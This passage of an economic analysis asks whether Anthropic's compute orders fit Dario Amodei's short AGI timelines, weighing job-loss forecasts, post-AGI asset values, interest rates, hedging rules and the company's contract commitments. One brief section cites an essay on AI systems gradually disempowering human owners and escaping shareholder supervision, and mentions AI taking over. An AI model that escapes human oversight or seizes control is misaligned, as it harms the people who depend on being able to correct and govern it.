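In May 2025 he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. In the January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI would "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years", although AI more capable than everyone might be only one to two years away.

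Amodei's January forecast already assumed slow adoption. AI might surpass everyone within two years, but it could take five to disrupt half of the most exposed jobs. By Ojha's account, Amodei said he had not predicted a more sudden change because large companies are cautious. He was therefore applying the lag to jobs before Patel challenged him about compute, which makes it less likely that he invented it as an excuse.

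AI could also replace half of entry-level office workers while bringing in far less than trillions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts US output at more than $30 trillion a year and workers' share at about 60%, or roughly $18 trillion. Suppose entry-level office workers earn a tenth of that. Replacing half of them would save employers $900 billion a year, and if AI companies received a fifth of the savings, they would earn $180 billion. Amodei expected the industry to earn that much before the geniuses raised its revenue to trillions, so his forecast of these job losses is compatible with a lag between AGI and the revenue it brings.

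The unemployment figures are harder to reconcile with slow adoption. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so at a rate of 20%, about another 16% of workers would be unemployed. Anthropic classifies 62% of workers as knowledge workers. If all the job losses were among knowledge workers, about a quarter would lose their jobs.

That is worse than the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed in 2030, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and the economy grows by 15% a year. Anthropic thinks this would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. In the middle scenario, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it without AI. Unemployment reaches only 4.6%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The researchers attach no probabilities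 to these scenarios, but in their model slow adoption does not lead to mass unemployment.

In the 2025 interview Amodei also described a possible scenario, which he did not present as his forecast, in which the economy grows 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. The economist Aaron Sojourner told CNN (2025) that this combination would require a 30% jump in labor productivity. If output rises by 10% while the share of the workforce with jobs falls from 96% to 80%, each remaining worker has to produce about 32% more. If the job losses were spread over five years of such growth, productivity would still have to rise by 14% a year, compared with the 2% to 3% that Sojourner cited for the 1980s and 1990s, when computers were spreading. Someone who expects this scenario cannot also expect AI companies to wait five years for large revenue.

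Jobs could also disappear before AI earns much revenue, because employers may stop hiring when they merely expect AI to do the work. The 2025 Axios report described executives pausing new job listings until they knew whether AI could do those jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

So far the unemployment data look more like slow adoption. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised US unemployment and that he did not expect a noticeable rise from it within a year. He did see weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie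 and Wu, 2026) also found no jump in graduates' unemployment that summer. McCrory's forecast supports Anthropic's caution in ordering compute, but it makes the early part of Amodei's one-to-five-year range look unlikely.

Amodei has given different accounts of how AI will affect jobs. Lichtenberg writes that in May 2026 Amodei suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, people can expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June Amodei said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Asked that month whether his original forecast still stood, he said he was "still the same order of concern" but gave no new number, according to Telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions of jobs*.

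Fortune (2025) reported that another Anthropic employee, the researcher Sholto Douglas, predicted in June 2025 that the number of white-collar workers would drop within two to five years even if AI progress stalled. This is in effect a forecast of the lag alone, because without further progress the only delay would be the time companies take to adopt existing AI. His range is close to the one to five years that Amodei later gave Patel for revenue.

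## Whether capital keeps its value after AGI

Slow revenue justifies a twenty-year contract only if the buyer also expects the electricity, land or buildings to be worth having once AGI is used across the economy. The post-AGI payoff ratio, *m*, measures this. In the earlier example of a twenty-year asset that costs 100, the buyer broke even at an *m* of about 0.76 if the hazard rate was 25%.

### What decides the ratio

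An asset's income after AGI depends on the price of what it supplies, the amount it can still sell, and the part of the proceeds that its owner keeps. With each taken relative to its level before AGI:

*m* = price × quantity × owner's share

Suppose AGI doubles the price of electricity, a power plant runs as much as before, and a new tax takes half its income. Then *m* is 1, and the owner is as well off as before.

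Demand for power plants, grid connections and data-center shells (the buildings, cooling and wiring, without the chips) is fairly safe, because AGI would run on computers that need all three. The essayist L Rudolf L argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that money will buy results more easily than ever once AI can do people's work. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that different kinds of capital would fare very differently. A nuclear plant that powers the AIs should be valuable, provided its owners keep it, but the AIs may have no reason to accept government-issued money.

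The price is harder to predict. If electricity became scarce, companies would build more power plants, and AGI might help them build faster, so a high price could last only a few years. Land may stay cheap for longer. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, notes that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. It estimates that natural resources' share of world income is about 5% or less and finds few signs that the share is rising. It expects the share to approach 100% eventually, though, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. A data center's site is valuable today mainly for its permits and grid connection, which rivals can eventually get too.

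Assets that AGI could replace are less likely to keep their value. Rudolf L argues that talent is hard to buy today because gifted people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to be hired. With AI, anyone with enough chips could run copies of the best researcher. This would help a company that owns chips and hurt one whose main advantage is a staff that rivals cannot poach. Software could also lose value, since AGI could rewrite it cheaply. A brand may keep its value longer, because customers will still have to decide whom to trust.

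An AI company's own models may be the assets most likely to lose their value. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that customers pay for how much better a model is than its rivals, so a competitor's advance lowers the model's value even though the model has not changed. Anthropic's reliance on models less than six months old is consistent with this theory. Zhang and Zhang also expect cheaper AI to lead customers to build products that use far more of it, which raises total demand for compute.

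*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) draws a similar contrast for the very long run. In its scenario where human thinking is no longer essential to production, capital's share of income approaches 100%, while the shares of human work and AI services approach zero. In that case, owning a data center after AGI would be better than owning the model running in it.

### How quickly chips go out of date

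AGI would still need chips, but better chips can displace old ones. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, suggests that wear might take 5% of a chip's value each year and newer models another 20% to 30%. These are plausible guesses. In their accounts, companies assume a slower decline. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the working life it assumes for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta lengthened its to five and a half. Companies use these assumptions to spread the cost of servers over time, and the resale value of the chips might be quite different from their value in the accounts.

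Rents in 2026 suggest that chips a company no longer wants can still earn a lot when compute is scarce. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 after SpaceX had moved Grok's training to a newer site. If the roughly $800 million a month that Google pays SpaceX covers only its 110,000 or so Nvidia chips, each brings in about $87,000 a year, though that rent also covers power and the building. Such chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so the owner could recover the price quickly even if they were obsolete in three years. But these rents reflect a shortage and would fall if supply caught up.

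AGI could raise or lower *m* for chips. It might design better chips sooner, which would make existing ones less valuable. But a chip that could run a system able to do a $100,000 job would be worth renting for nearly that much, until there were enough chips to bring the price down.

Fast obsolescence also makes the value of chips depend less on what happens after AGI, because more of their income arrives early. The cluster in the earlier example cost 100 and returned 29 a year for five years, which made it worth 120 without AGI. If its income instead fell by 30% a year, it would have to start at about 59 a year to be worth the same amount. At a hazard rate of 25% and an *m* of 0, it would then be worth about 83, compared with 71 when income was steady. It would break even at an *m* of about 0.47 instead of 0.60.

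### Capital's share and capital's return

Trammell and Patel expect capital as a whole to do very well. Extra tools add little without more workers to use them, so accumulating capital has tended to lower the income from each unit and raise wages. If AI and robots can do all the work, extra machines stay useful, and the owners of capital eventually receive nearly all income.

Economic Forces doubts that capital's share would get that far. The share might stop at 70% or 80%, because people add machines only while the return covers obsolescence and wear and compensates them for waiting. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, every additional machine has to yield at least 33% a year, however many already exist.

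Neither view determines *m*, because capital's share of income can grow while the income is spread over many more machines. Suppose AGI raises capital's share from 40% to 90%, while output grows tenfold and the stock of capital thirtyfold. Owners' total income rises more than twentyfold, but average income per unit of capital falls to 0.75 of its earlier level. This average *m* of 0.75 is slightly less than the twenty-year asset requires.

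### Saving to own a share of AI labor

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives people a further reason to hold capital when AGI arrives. In this model AI replaces all human labor at once, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30%. The total amount of labor stays the same, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth on that day:

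share of AI labor ∝ (household's capital ÷ average capital)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same share of AI labor. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, and higher values of λ favor the rich more strongly.

Households therefore save to get ahead of one another. Since they are identical in the model, they all save the same amount, so everyone consumes less and nobody's share changes. Interest rates also rise, because only capital brings a claim on AI labor, and people who lend money instead of buying capital want compensation for giving up that claim. Maresca calculated first-year rates for two sets of AGI dates. One is based on estimates by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and the other, based on the forecasting site Metaculus, puts more weight on the near term.

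| λ | 1-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 matters much more than raising it from 1 to 4. But when λ is 1, households initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Real people must pay expenses such as rent, and they disagree about AGI, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

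Maresca puts the interest rate after AGI at about 35%. People who expect to be 30% richer next year have little reason to postpone spending, so they lend only at a high rate. But the paper's formula, (1 + growth) ÷ 0.99 − 1, gives 31% for growth of 30%.

Ordinary capital also earns far more after AGI in this model. Before anyone expects AGI, a unit of capital brings in about 5% of its cost each year, including 2.5% to cover depreciation. Once the economy has settled after AGI, that unit brings in about 34%, which makes *m* more than 6. However, the model has only one kind of good, and households can turn capital back into consumption at any time. Machines in the model never become obsolete or get stuck in the wrong place, so the result may hold for capital on average but be badly wrong for a particular data center.

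### How much investment automation could justify

*GATE* (2025), a model built by the research group Epoch AI, models the amount of investment rather than its price. In the model, investment buys compute and research, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The 2026 budgets of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together come to about 3% of that. The figure is so large mainly because AI that could do all work would take over much of what people earn in wages, so getting it even slightly sooner is worth a great deal.

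This seems to support Patel's complaint that Anthropic buys too little compute. But GATE models a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit, and a company receives only part of that benefit. Potlogea and Ho tried to allow for this by making the planner undervalue research, which barely changed the first year's investment. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks cut that investment to about 15% of world output, still many times what anyone spends. They could not identify the cause of the gap between the model and actual spending, and took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little.

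The gap may instead reflect faults in the model. With its default settings, GATE predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Even the companies with the boldest forecasts fall far short of GATE's investment figures, so a shortfall doesn't show whether a leader is sincere.

*GATE* also contains no prices or interest rates, so it cannot be used to estimate what an existing asset would earn. Investment of $25 trillion a year would enormously increase demand for power, but it would also add so much compute that an older data center might earn less than it does now.

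### When keeping its income is not enough

The earlier formula discounted income at 8% a year both before and after AGI. If the rate jumps to 35% when AGI arrives, later income is worth much less, so an asset can lose most of its value even if its earnings don't fall. Trammell and Patel likewise expect dividends to rise even though share prices may fall.

At a hazard rate of 25%, the twenty-year asset with an *m* of 1 would be worth about 62, compared with 120 if rates had stayed at 8%. To break even, it would need to earn about two and a half times as much after AGI as before. The chips would still break even with an *m* below 1, because they do not last long enough to lose much income to the higher rate.

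| Discount rate after AGI | *m* needed by the twenty-year asset | *m* needed by the five-year chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.73 |
| 35% | 2.47 | 0.91 |

The jump to 35% depends on growth of about 30% a year. With growth of 10%, Maresca's formula gives a rate of about 11%, and the twenty-year asset needs an *m* of only about 0.92. Long-lived assets therefore lose the most value under the forecasts of fastest growth, unless they also benefit from that growth. Average capital in Maresca's model does benefit, with an *m* above 6, but a power plant contracted to sell its output at today's price does not.

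### The two sides of a long contract

All of these figures are for a company that pays 100 of its own money on the first day. Companies often borrow instead, and a rise in interest rates helps a borrower whose rate is fixed.

Suppose a company borrows 100 for thirty years at a fixed 6%, and AGI pushes rates to 35% after three years. The lender still receives only 6 a year when new loans pay 35, so the debt is worth about 17. The company could buy it back at that price from a willing seller, or keep paying 6% while earning 35% elsewhere. The lender, rather than the company, bet against AGI by fixing the rate, and has lost about 83.

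If the company spent the loan on the twenty-year asset and *m* is 1, the asset is worth about 34 when AGI arrives, which is a third of its cost but twice the value of the debt. From then on, the asset is worth more than the debt as long as *m* is above 0.5. A leader who expects AGI soon can therefore reasonably borrow to buy something that would be a poor use of the company's own cash.

A long power contract can work similarly. Paying about 10 a year for twenty years has the same present value, at 8%, as paying 100 at the start. If the rate stays at 8%, a customer needs an *m* of 0.76 either way. If it jumps to 35% with AGI, a customer who paid at the start needs 2.5, but one who pays yearly needs only about 0.60, because any later losses are discounted more heavily and offset less of the profit made before AGI. The company that built the plant and sold its power at a fixed price is in the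 same position as the lender. It has already spent the money, and it will collect the same payments however valuable electricity becomes.

Falling prices could undo much of the borrower's gain. Maresca's 35% is a real interest rate, meaning it is adjusted for inflation, but payments on most loans are not. If AGI made goods so cheap that prices fell by 20% a year, a real rate of 35% would correspond to a nominal rate of only 8%, and the 6% debt would still be worth about 78. Central banks would presumably try to prevent such a fall, though nobody has tested whether they could.

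### Alphabet's hundred-year bond

In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold a bond that it does not have to repay for 100 years. A short AGI timeline makes the bond more attractive to Alphabet if the rate is fixed and AGI raises interest rates, because Alphabet, as the borrower, would keep paying the earlier, lower rate.

Nearly all the gain from a hundred-year bond comes from fixing the rate for the first few decades. If bonds pay 6%, again for illustration, and rates reach 35% after three years, a ten-year bond would then be worth about 27 per 100 of face value. A thirty-year or hundred-year bond would be worth about 17.

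A company with no interest in AGI might sell the same bond, because it secures money for a century and there is demand for very long bonds from investors such as pension funds and life insurers, which owe payments decades from now. Higher interest rates would reduce the present value of those payments along with the value of the bond, so a pension fund may buy the bond to reduce its risk, without any view about AGI. Alphabet's sale is therefore probably very weak evidence about expectations for AGI, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

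### What interest rates imply about timelines

Economists have also used interest rates to test what investors believe. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that both good and bad outcomes from advanced AI would raise real rates, because people have less need to save if they expect to be much richer and no reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone. In the forum post where they first made this argument, they noted that real rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans were low, and concluded that either such AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

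The leaders of AI companies have to believe the second. If they are right, long fixed-rate loans are far too cheap, and a company that expects AGI soon should want a lot of them. It should also consider its own shares underpriced, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on selling shares and notes that convert into shares. This is only weak evidence against their stated timelines, since few lenders would give a young company with large losses a cheap thirty-year loan.

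Maresca's results make low rates even harder to reconcile with short timelines, because competition for AI labor pushes rates up further. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can mean more of what people already buy, or things that no one can buy today. Someone who expected AGI to offer a much longer life at a price might save more. Several of Rudolf L's readers wanted money after AGI for such reasons, and if enough investors agreed with them, rates could stay low even with AGI close.

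The evidence from AI releases also does not clearly support the simple prediction that bond yields rise when investors expect AGI sooner. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) cites earlier work by Andrews and Farboodi, who found that US bond yields fell around the release of mostly proprietary models. Björkegren added models that anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in the opposite direction after those releases. Investors seem to care about who will control AI and profit from it as well as how soon it comes, so low interest rates do not reliably show how soon they expect AGI.

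### How owners could lose out

High earnings help an owner only if the owner still receives them. If a company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of losing the twenty-year asset entirely when AGI arrives, *m* has to be about 1.02 in the other cases for the average to reach 0.76.

Taxes are the most ordinary danger to the value of capital. Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive and preferably global tax on capital, because they expect inequality to become extreme without one. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, classify the main proposals for sharing the gains with everyone. Potlogea and Ho list fear of punitive taxes as one possible reason that investors put so much less into AI than GATE predicts.

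Economic Forces objects that savers can escape a capital tax by not building new capital, which would lower wages. Capital can also move abroad, and Trammell and Patel expect this to become easier because new machines would not need local workers and could go wherever taxes are low. But the owner of an existing data center has already built it and cannot move the land, the building or the grid connection, so a government could tax these assets heavily without driving them away. These are also the assets AGI is most likely to need, so even if what they supply sells for a high price, the owner may keep a smaller share of it.

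Rudolf L thinks large-scale redistribution is unlikely, based on a history of inequality that finds only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have greatly reduced inequality. This is only partly reassuring for the owner of a power plant, because the first three also tend to destroy property or transfer it to someone else.

Owners could also lose control gradually. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them to the landed aristocrats who owned most of Europe's capital before the Industrial Revolution. Factories and railways became more valuable than farmland, and most of the gains went to newcomers. If newcomers took 1% of the total in each round of investment, the original owners would still hold half after 69 rounds, but at 50% they would be down to an eighth after three. The essay predicts that AI systems would be the new newcomers, and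 that human shareholders would struggle to supervise companies run by faster and better-informed AIs.

But a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy can still grow in value, as the essay acknowledges. An aristocrat who kept a coal field profited from industrialization. Gradual dilution should therefore worry a company that wants to remain powerful much more than one that wants its power plant to pay for itself. But if humans suddenly lost control and AI took over or killed everyone, the owners' *m* would be 0.

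Property law might change even without a takeover. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of Trammell and Patel's essay, quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who doubts that the property laws of 2025 would still govern such powerful AI. Other critics accept that property will survive but question whether owning more of it would matter. One of Rudolf L's readers asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they could not do with half of one.

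OpenAI similarly warned investors in its for-profit arm to think of their investment in the spirit of a donation, because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. This weakens the case for long-lived assets in particular. A leader who took the warning literally would count only what a power plant earned before AGI, which in the twenty-year example is worth 36 of the 100 it cost. Borrowing would still make sense to that leader, because repaying a debt after money had lost its role would cost very little.

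## Hedging against a wrong date and avoiding bankruptcy

An asset that stays valuable after AGI helps only a company that is still in business then. The fifth reply is that leaders may be wrong about the date. A company that orders the compute it would need if AGI came early could go bankrupt if AGI, or the revenue from it, comes a little later than that.

### Amodei's arithmetic

Amodei used Anthropic's growth to explain the danger to Patel. The company began 2026 with annualized revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring revenue to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He had to decide in early 2026 how much compute to have by then. Ordering enough to match that revenue would have cost $1 trillion a year for five years, or $5 trillion.

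If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion, and the company would owe $750 billion a year more than it earned. If revenue took an extra year to reach $1 trillion, the gap would start at $900 billion. Amodei therefore chose an order that could support revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted that it would be too small if tenfold growth continued.

He also claimed that a company with revenue of $800 billion would go bankrupt if it had bought $1 trillion of compute. This seems exaggerated, because a company that had multiplied its sales eightyfold in two years might well find investors to cover the missing $200 billion. OpenAI found investors in 2025 when its revenue covered only 38% of its costs, although the sums were much smaller.

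The example also assumes that a company spends all of its expected revenue on compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $2 earned for each dollar spent. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion in revenue would order $500 billion of compute, and could still pay for it if revenue were half the forecast. Fivefold growth would still ruin the company, because it would be $250 billion short every year.

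### How much to order when demand is uncertain

A business that has to order before it knows demand can use a standard rule, which textbooks often illustrate with a newspaper seller deciding how many copies to buy each morning. Another dollar of compute is worth ordering if the profit it would bring, multiplied by the chance that customers will want it, exceeds the loss if it sits idle, multiplied by the chance that they won't. The company should keep ordering until:

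chance that the order covers demand = cost of falling short ÷ (cost of falling short + cost of overshooting)

If a dollar of compute earns two dollars, ordering a dollar too little loses $1 of profit and ordering a dollar too much wastes $1. These costs are equal, so the company should order for its median forecast. If each surplus dollar also adds $2 of expected bankruptcy cost, ordering a dollar too much costs $3. The $1 cost of ordering too little is then one-quarter of the combined $4, so the company should order for its 25th-percentile forecast, which has a 75% chance of being too low.

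A bankruptcy cost of $2 per surplus dollar is high. A company worth $1 trillion would face that cost if every $10 billion of surplus compute raised its chance of failing by two percentage points.

Suppose a company's forecast for two years ahead has a median of $250 billion in annual revenue, with a one-in-ten chance of $1 trillion or more and the same chance of $63 billion or less. If the forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the rule gives these orders:

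| Expected bankruptcy cost per surplus dollar | Forecast to order for | Annual revenue the order can serve | Compute order per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50th percentile | $250 billion | $125 billion |
| $1 | 33rd percentile | $157 billion | $78 billion |
| $2 | 25th percentile | $120 billion | $60 billion |
| $8 | 10th percentile | $63 billion | $31 billion |

Two leaders with identical forecasts could therefore place orders that differ by a factor of four. But hedging justifies ordering far below the median only if failure is very costly.

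At a *New York Times* conference in December 2025, Amodei said he wanted to buy an amount of compute that left Anthropic confident "even in the 10th percentile scenario", according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. If he meant that Anthropic orders only enough compute to serve its 10th-percentile demand, he would have to put the bankruptcy cost at about $8 per surplus dollar, which is hard to believe.

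He more likely meant that Anthropic should still be able to pay its bills if revenue were that low. He added that the company's margins determine how much room for error it has. In the example, revenue of $63 billion would pay for $63 billion of compute, twice as much as Anthropic would need to serve those customers. An order of that size roughly matches the 26th-percentile forecast, so his rule implies a bankruptcy cost of a little under $2, which is cautious but not absurdly so.

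A belief in short timelines raises both the cost of buying too little compute and the cost of buying too much. If a dollar of compute earned $5 because AGI was close, each dollar of shortfall would cost $4. A company with no fear of bankruptcy should then order for its 80th-percentile forecast. A bankruptcy cost of $11 per surplus dollar would lower the order to the 25th percentile. A leader who expects AGI soon also thinks the company is worth more, so its failure would cost more, but the bankruptcy cost would have to rise more than fivefold to justify the same caution as before.

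Being able to rent compute at short notice is another reason to order less. If a company can rent whatever it lacks for 50% more than the usual price, each dollar of shortfall costs only an extra $0.50. The rule then gives the 33rd percentile even with no risk of bankruptcy. Anthropic rented a great deal this way. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), its short-term compute came to $5.0 billion in the third quarter, compared with a total compute and infrastructure bill of $9.9 billion. But this depended on someone having spare chips, which would probably be scarce if AGI were visibly close.

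### Who would pay for a failure

Lenders charge for some of this risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of loans that pay for Google-designed chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. The chip company Broadcom has promised to cover up to $29 billion of losses on most of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. One large group of lenders with this protection charges 5.75% interest, while lenders without it charge 8.5%.

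The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so only part of the 2.75-percentage-point difference is due to Broadcom's promise. If they expected to lose half their money in a default, that difference would compensate them for an extra default risk of about 5.5% a year. Lenders usually want more than compensation for their expected losses, so they probably thought the risk was smaller.

Broadcom's promise also means that Anthropic's shareholders would not bear the whole loss from ordering too much. Google similarly backs part of the rent on data centers built for Anthropic. A company that cared only about its shareholders could therefore afford to order somewhat more than the rule suggests.

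According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the company has a legal duty to balance its owners' interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. If the founders think AGI would go worse without Anthropic, they would lose more in a bankruptcy than the value of their shares. An outsider cannot easily tell how much more, so a modest order could reflect either fear of bankruptcy or doubt about when AGI will arrive.

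### Patel's objection

Patel thought that even Amodei's slowest scenario, with trillions in revenue by 2030, called for larger orders than Anthropic seemed to be placing. Amodei estimated that the whole industry would spend $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2028, but he did not specify Anthropic's share. A company responsible for a quarter of that spending would spend $250 billion to $375 billion.

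Amodei also pointed out that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027. That is a good reason not to order $10 trillion of compute, but it isn't a good reason not to order a few hundred billion dollars' worth.

Five-year contracts strengthen Patel's case. Compute that becomes available at the end of 2027 would still be running in 2032, well after revenue is expected to reach the trillions. Suppose the industry earns $250 billion in 2028, $750 billion in 2029 and $2 trillion in each of the next three years, and that Anthropic can win a third of it. If Anthropic orders $300 billion of compute a year, enough to serve up to $600 billion of annual revenue, it would earn about $2.1 trillion over five years and pay $1.5 trillion for the compute.

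But it would lose $217 billion in 2028 and another $50 billion in 2029 before making any profit. Those losses total about twice the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in September 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

If Amodei's slowest forecast is right, the larger order would be profitable, but Anthropic could place it only if investors agreed to cover the early losses. Investors who doubted the forecast would refuse. Anthropic's caution may therefore reflect investors' doubts about AGI more than Amodei's own. This is the best defense of the gap between his forecasts and his orders, but it becomes weaker as investors become willing to provide more money.

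Amodei's preferences may matter too. In a December 2025 interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center, because a data center costs money rather than making it. Someone who cared only about reaching AGI first might well choose the data center.

### What Anthropic has signed

Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had committed to at least $265.6 billion of purchases from suppliers, up from $54.6 billion at the start of the year. Its leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion.

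In December 2025, Amodei did not know whether Anthropic's 2026 revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion. By May, annualized revenue was already $47 billion, near the top of his range, and Anthropic then ordered far more. A leader who was hedging would do this, but so would the head of any fast-growing software company, so an outsider can infer little about AGI from the larger orders.

The largest contracts differ greatly in how easily Anthropic can leave them. These terms come from Sean and from Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*:

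| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

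The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay commitments and add up to $276.2 billion.

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is 15 cents for every dollar it has to pay suppliers in the year after September. Anthropic has been offering customers discounts in exchange for multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would reduce the mismatch.

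### Why the published totals differ

Newspapers and analysts have put Anthropic's commitments at from about $475 billion to $895 billion, because they used different versions of the filing and counted different contracts. The October version left the total blank, so reporters had to add up separate figures, some of which overlap.

The November 2 amendment listed commitments of all kinds totaling $895.4 billion. A November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

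| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts, including the full SpaceX amount |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimate for Google-designed chips in 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Cape Fear Advisors | All purchases and leases, including conditional ones |

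Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, which appears to be an error, because Global Data Center Hub's figures for that day, taken from the same filing, total only about $105 billion. The estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips is not comparable with the rest, since Anthropic left it out of its table of commitments.

Anthropic may not have to pay the full $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing or permits, or belongs to contracts that a party can end. For example, Anthropic would not owe $34.9 billion of its contract with the cloud company Lambda if Lambda failed to lease a site. The remaining commitments total about $682 billion, and some of these may be avoidable too.

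The conditions happen to give Anthropic some protection. Suppliers are most likely to lose their financing when investors lose faith in AI, and Anthropic's sales would probably be weak then too. But a supplier could run out of money while demand was strong, and Anthropic would then lose compute it needed.

### How bad a slump Anthropic could survive

The timing of the payments matters more for bankruptcy than the total. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. If the payments after the first year are spread evenly, they come to about $117 billion a year until 2031. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute costs, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support those payments, roughly three times its annualized revenue in that quarter.

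Sean counts $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at Anthropic, before any money from the stock market listing. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and cash costs other than compute stayed at about $23 billion, Anthropic would run out of money around the middle of 2029. If revenue immediately fell by half, it would last until about mid-2028. It could last longer by ending the SpaceX contracts or selling more shares, although a company with collapsing sales might find few buyers.

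This fits Amodei's claim in February that things would have to go "pretty badly" before Anthropic was in financial trouble. It also means bankruptcy was a much weaker reason for restraint in autumn 2026 than at the start of the year. Revenue of $200 billion is modest compared with the trillions forecast for the industry by 2030. A leader who believed that forecast could safely have signed for more compute, but did not need to yet, because there was still time to order it for 2029 and 2030.

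### Buildings first, chips later

Anthropic's stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are the chips that run AI). It orders compute 12 to 18 months before the compute becomes available, but waits to choose chips for its dedicated buildings until it has a better idea of what it needs.

Chips account for most of the cost of a data center. Epoch AI's figures suggest about $10.6 billion of construction debt for each gigawatt of data center capacity, compared with $34.5 billion of debt for a little over a gigawatt of chips. A company that commits only to the building therefore postpones about three-quarters of the spending.

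Leasing an empty building gives a company a real option to fill it later. In the earlier example, a data center cost 100 and was equally likely to be worth 180 or 40, and everyone would know which in a year. Building at once gained 10 on average, and waiting was worth about 37. Suppose 25 of the cost is for the building and 75 for the chips. A company that pays for the building now, and buys chips only if the data center will be worth 180, has a 50% chance of gaining 105 next year. That chance is worth about 24 today, after subtracting the 25 paid for the building.

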